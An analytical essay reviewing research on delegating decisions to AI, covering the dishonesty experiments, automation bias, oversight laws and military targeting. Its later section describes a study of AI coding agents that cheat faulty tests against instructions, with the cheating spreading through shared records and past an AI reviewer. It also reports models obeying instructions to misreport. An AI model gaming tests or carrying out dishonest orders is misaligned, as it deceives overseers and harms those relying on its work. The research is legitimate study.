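*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of experiments on whether people are less honest when a machine acts for them. The researchers showed participants ten die rolls and paid them according to the numbers they reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six, so anyone could earn more by lying. Hundreds of studies have used this task, which predicts misconduct outside the laboratory, such as fare-dodging.

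In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or left the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

| Method | What the participant did | Participants | Share who chose honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | 152 | 95% |
| Rules | Specified which number the program should report for each possible roll | 142 | About 75% |
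| Training data | Picked an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | 150 | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 153 | About 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those offered a program could choose whether to use it. About half used it, and honesty fell in almost the same way.

Köbis and colleagues think people avoid lying partly because they don't want to see themselves as liars. Turning a dial towards profit lets them avoid spelling out the lie, as they would have to if they wrote the rule "if the die shows a one, report a six". The dial may exaggerate the effect, since only one of its seven settings counted as honest, but the main pattern also held for the size of the reported numbers. An officer who had to write "attack even if civilians are nearby" might likewise hesitate more than one who set a weapon to maximise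 enemy losses. This supports designing human control so that people have to state what they are asking for.

The team then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine, and found no good evidence that they asked the machine to cheat more. But human delegates carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 95 per cent of such instructions in the die task and about 60 per cent in a similar experiment on tax, in which honest reporting sent 35 per cent of a participant's earnings to the Red Cross. In the tax experiment, people did ask machines for slightly more dishonesty, intending them to declare 82.9 per cent of the income, compared with 85.0 per cent for human delegates.

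Warnings helped, but a general reminder about fairness had little effect on three of the four models. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, which the researchers had to add to the end of each user's message. Developers have since replaced all four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so the percentages may not hold for current systems, but the danger they illustrate is more lasting. A commander who gives soldiers an unlawful order risks refusal, but does not face that risk with a machine that always complies. This is a reason to keep people in the chain of command, or at least to build machines that refuse some orders.

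Other experiments had less worrying results. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, partners treated participants about equally well whether the participants had chosen to let a language model decide for them or it had taken over at random. Players often delegated when they could do so secretly, but payoffs did not fall. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found a benefit from delegation in a game where a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Handing a decision to a machine therefore does not generally make people selfish. It seems more dangerous when the person stands to gain from wrongdoing that their instructions don't mention.

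Even a well-behaved machine might change people over time. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people choose AI agents to deal with others for them. In the model, a technology that at first increases cooperation can later make cooperative preferences rarer, and so reduce demand for itself. The model builds on work by Köbis and colleagues, among others, but does not retest it, and it shows only what could happen under its assumptions.

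### Taking a machine's advice

Many armies plan to let a machine recommend and a person decide. This works only if the person can tell good advice from bad. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject its advice despite evidence that the machine is reliable.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

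People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, those who knew least about AI had about a 20 per cent chance of switching, compared with 25 per cent for people with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge may make people too trusting, although switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the others did so in 9.0 per cent, counting trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18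 per cent for the others. Cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been extensively tested.

This is encouraging evidence for training, but it doesn't prove that training made the difference. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly. The others identified 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the groups took the test three years apart, and no lives depended on the answers.

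Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That would make distrust far more common than excessive trust, but the figure may be too high. The number of trials is roughly what one would expect if the researchers had counted every easy round with AI advice, including those where the person's first answer already agreed with it.

Both kinds of mistake have killed people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. In 2003 two accidents with Patriot missile batteries killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to errors in the automated systems and partly to an established practice of leaving them on automatic settings.

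Better machines may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen a thousand correct recommendations has little reason to examine the next one closely, so he may be least prepared for a rare mistake.

### Laws that require a human

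In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, but an agency can avoid the restriction by having an employee sign each decision. Others leave the final decision to an official's discretion. The strictest policies require "meaningful" oversight, usually by someone who understands the algorithm, can overrule it and considers all the relevant information.

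Green finds little evidence that people can do what these policies expect. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Detroit police arrested a man based on a clearly wrong match. American judges often make the opposite mistake and overrule algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and automation bias can persist after training and explicit instructions to check.

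Green argues that weak oversight can also be worse than none, because it reassures the public and encourages agencies to adopt faulty systems. An agency can praise the algorithm when things go well and blame the employee who approved its output when they go badly.

This is a serious objection to requiring a signature, but not to human control in general. Green is discussing the judgement people exercise when an algorithm produces a particular result. A commander who tests a weapon, restricts where it can operate and keeps the power to recall it exercises a different kind of control. Green does not recommend leaving governments to depend on autonomous algorithms either. Under Green's proposal, agencies would have to justify each use in writing, with evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and obtain public approval before they started. An army following this approach would plant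 false targets among a machine's recommendations and count how many its officers caught.

### Approving targets in a hurry

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz argues that AI targeting weakens moral judgement even when a person makes the final choice. Software selects the "objects of interest" and presents them faster than anyone could find them unaided. The operator then tends to rely on quick, automatic thinking, which suppresses doubt and overlooks missing evidence. The operator gradually starts to see the machine as the expert and becomes a component of the system.

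Schwarz bases this criticism on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control, which requires people to act from a decision process of their own. An officer who only confirms a screen's suggestion may not meet that condition. Schwarz argues persuasively that officers are under pressure to accept such suggestions, but sometimes implies that nobody could resist it. The cadets usually rejected wrong advice, even in a hurried task, so how much judgement people keep probably depends on training, workload and time.

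Reports about Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to identify suspected militants in Gaza, show how little time people might spend checking a machine's output. According to Fortune (2024), unnamed intelligence officers said that the system listed as many as 37,000 people at one point and was about 90 per cent accurate. They said they spent only seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the target was a man. The Conversation quotes one source who spent "20 seconds" on each target and described the role as a "rubber stamp".

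Fortune could not verify the officers' account, and the Israeli army says analysts must examine every target independently. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the two accounts differ but are partly compatible, and the ethical and legal issue is whether people vet a target after the machine's first search. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. They think the important choice was how much uncertainty commanders would accept.

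If the officers are right, rushing the reviews was also a choice. Thirty analysts could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days, spending ten minutes on each. Ten minutes might still not be enough to justify killing someone, but using the machine did not require limiting each review to 20 seconds.

A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 raises similar questions. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that Maven, the American AI targeting system, had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired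 American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

AI's part in the strike is still unresolved. But if Petraeus is right, having a person make the last decision did not save the children. A person who relies on the same old images as the machine is likely to make the same mistake. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. That could help if the verifying system draws on newer or different information.

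### Where machines do better

Some of this research supports delegation. Green cites studies in which algorithms made predictions relevant to public policy more accurately, fairly and consistently than officials. The crew of the Vincennes would also have done better if they had relied on their ship's computer. When judges overrule good predictions and make the results worse, requiring their approval harms the people it is supposed to protect.

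Machines can also save a great deal of labour. Kahn and colleagues describe an American army corps in which twenty people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is a strong reason to let software search through images and reports, but a weaker reason to let it choose whom to attack, since matching the earlier cell's performance does not mean making fewer fatal mistakes.

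The evidence from war is less favourable so far. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. Civilian harm rose after the technology arrived, and Shabibi found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. The timing alone does not prove that AI caused the increase, but the findings do not support Arkin's hope that machines will spare more civilians than soldiers do, at least for these early systems, which still had people in charge.

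Whether a machine does better than a person also depends on what counts as better. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka gives the example of a bank that wants to avoid bad loans and so may prefer a model that turns away many reliable borrowers to one that is more accurate overall. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, more often wrongly labelled Black people as likely to reoffend and white people as unlikely to. Two systems can therefore make the same number of errors but harm different people, so somebody has to decide which errors are worse before anyone can say that the machine does better.

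### An invented example

In an invented example, an army has to classify 10,000 vehicles as military or civilian. Human analysts get 4 per cent of them wrong, and their mistakes are independent of one another. A model gets only 2 per cent wrong, but all its mistakes concern one kind of vehicle. It mistakes all 200 of the canvas-topped minibuses that civilians use in a single valley for army lorries.

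The analysts make 400 mistakes and the model makes 200, but the model's mistakes all involve minibuses, and the analysts would misclassify only about 8 of those. Switching to the model raises the risk of a mistake from 4 per cent to 100 per cent for the people of the valley, and lowers it from 4 per cent to zero for everyone else. If 50 minibuses drive to market together, the analysts will probably misclassify about two, and the model will misclassify all 50.

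Now suppose a supervisor thoroughly checks one decision in 20 and can correct a mistake before anyone acts on it. With the analysts, the supervisor catches about 20 mistakes but can't tell from them where the other 380 are. With the model, every mistake the supervisor catches involves a minibus. If the supervisor sees the pattern at the third one and sends all later minibuses to the analysts, the model will have made about 60 mistakes by then, 57 of them uncorrected. The analysts will get about 6 of the remaining 140 minibuses wrong.

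| Arrangement | Uncorrected mistakes | Where they fall |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 400 | Spread across all vehicles |
| Analysts, with one decision in 20 checked | 380 | Spread across all vehicles |
| Model alone | 200 | All on minibuses |
| Model, with one decision in 20 checked and minibuses reassigned | About 63 | All on minibuses, mostly early ones |
| Model, with minibuses sent to analysts from the start | About 8 | All on minibuses |
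| Model, with a poor supervisor who reviews everything | 394 | 100 on minibuses, 294 on other vehicles |

The poor supervisor in the last row catches half of the model's mistakes but wrongly overrules 3 per cent of its 9,800 correct decisions. The result is almost as bad as having no model, and Green worries about this kind of failure. In the best arrangement, the machine makes most of the decisions and people handle the minibuses, but someone first has to discover that the model is weak on minibuses.

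These results assume that the supervisor can find out the truth. A supervisor who sees only the picture that misled the model might catch none of its errors. Real analysts' mistakes are not independent either. If the analysts all distrust the people of the valley, their errors will cluster there too, and replacing one tired analyst with another will not help.

### Mistakes that spread

In the example, the model's mistakes share a cause but don't lead to one another. When AI agents work in teams, one mistake can lead to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and failed correct code. They could submit honest code, report the fault, or cheat, against their instructions, by writing code designed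 only to pass the test.

In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. At that rate, a team of 16 whose members cheated independently would have about one cheat. But the teams shared a record of their members' work. Among agents who saw in this record that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. The underlying models were the same throughout but had different information in front of them, so even two copies of one program can behave very differently.

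Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which is a good result for delegating the checking to a machine. Yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing the cheat in the record, where it was nearly always labelled as rejected by the reviewer. The rejected code still showed them a method that worked. A designer could remove such code from the shared record as well as rejecting it.

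Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent in three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12 per cent. In smaller teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

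The cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, and in the large networks, every agent followed the rule on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so the percentages should not be applied directly to weapons. People copy one another's misconduct too, so the study does not show that human teams are safer. It does show that an army cannot reliably predict how many errors a group of agents will make by testing one agent alone and multiplying its error rate by the number of agents.

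For the same reason, a second AI system is a useful check only if it does not share the first one's weaknesses or learn to repeat its mistakes. A human supervisor is likewise a useful check only with separate evidence, enough time and the authority to stop the whole group of agents. A supervisor who has these and notices that the agents are mistaking minibuses for lorries can prevent the remaining attacks, even if the agents are better at identifying every other vehicle.

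### Keeping people able to take over

People can take over the difficult cases only if they stay good at them. Green cites research showing that automation can make the remaining human work harder and weaken people's skills. Suppose the analysts in the example spend a year without classifying anything, and their error rate on minibuses rises from 4 to 20 per cent. Sending them all 200 minibuses would then produce 40 mistakes instead of 8. An army that wants its analysts to be able to take over difficult cases has to give them regular practice, including on cases the machine could handle.

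Susienka thinks people should keep some decisions, such as sentencing someone to life in prison or refusing to pay for a life-saving treatment, even if a machine would always reach the same conclusion as an expert. Susienka argues that the person affected deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what is at stake, and that people who hand over such decisions lose some of their own capacity for responsibility. Error rates can't refute this argument, because it concerns what people owe one another. But like the dignity objection to autonomous weapons, it is harder to accept when the machine is clearly more accurate than when the two are equally accurate and a human decision doesn't make a mistake more likely.
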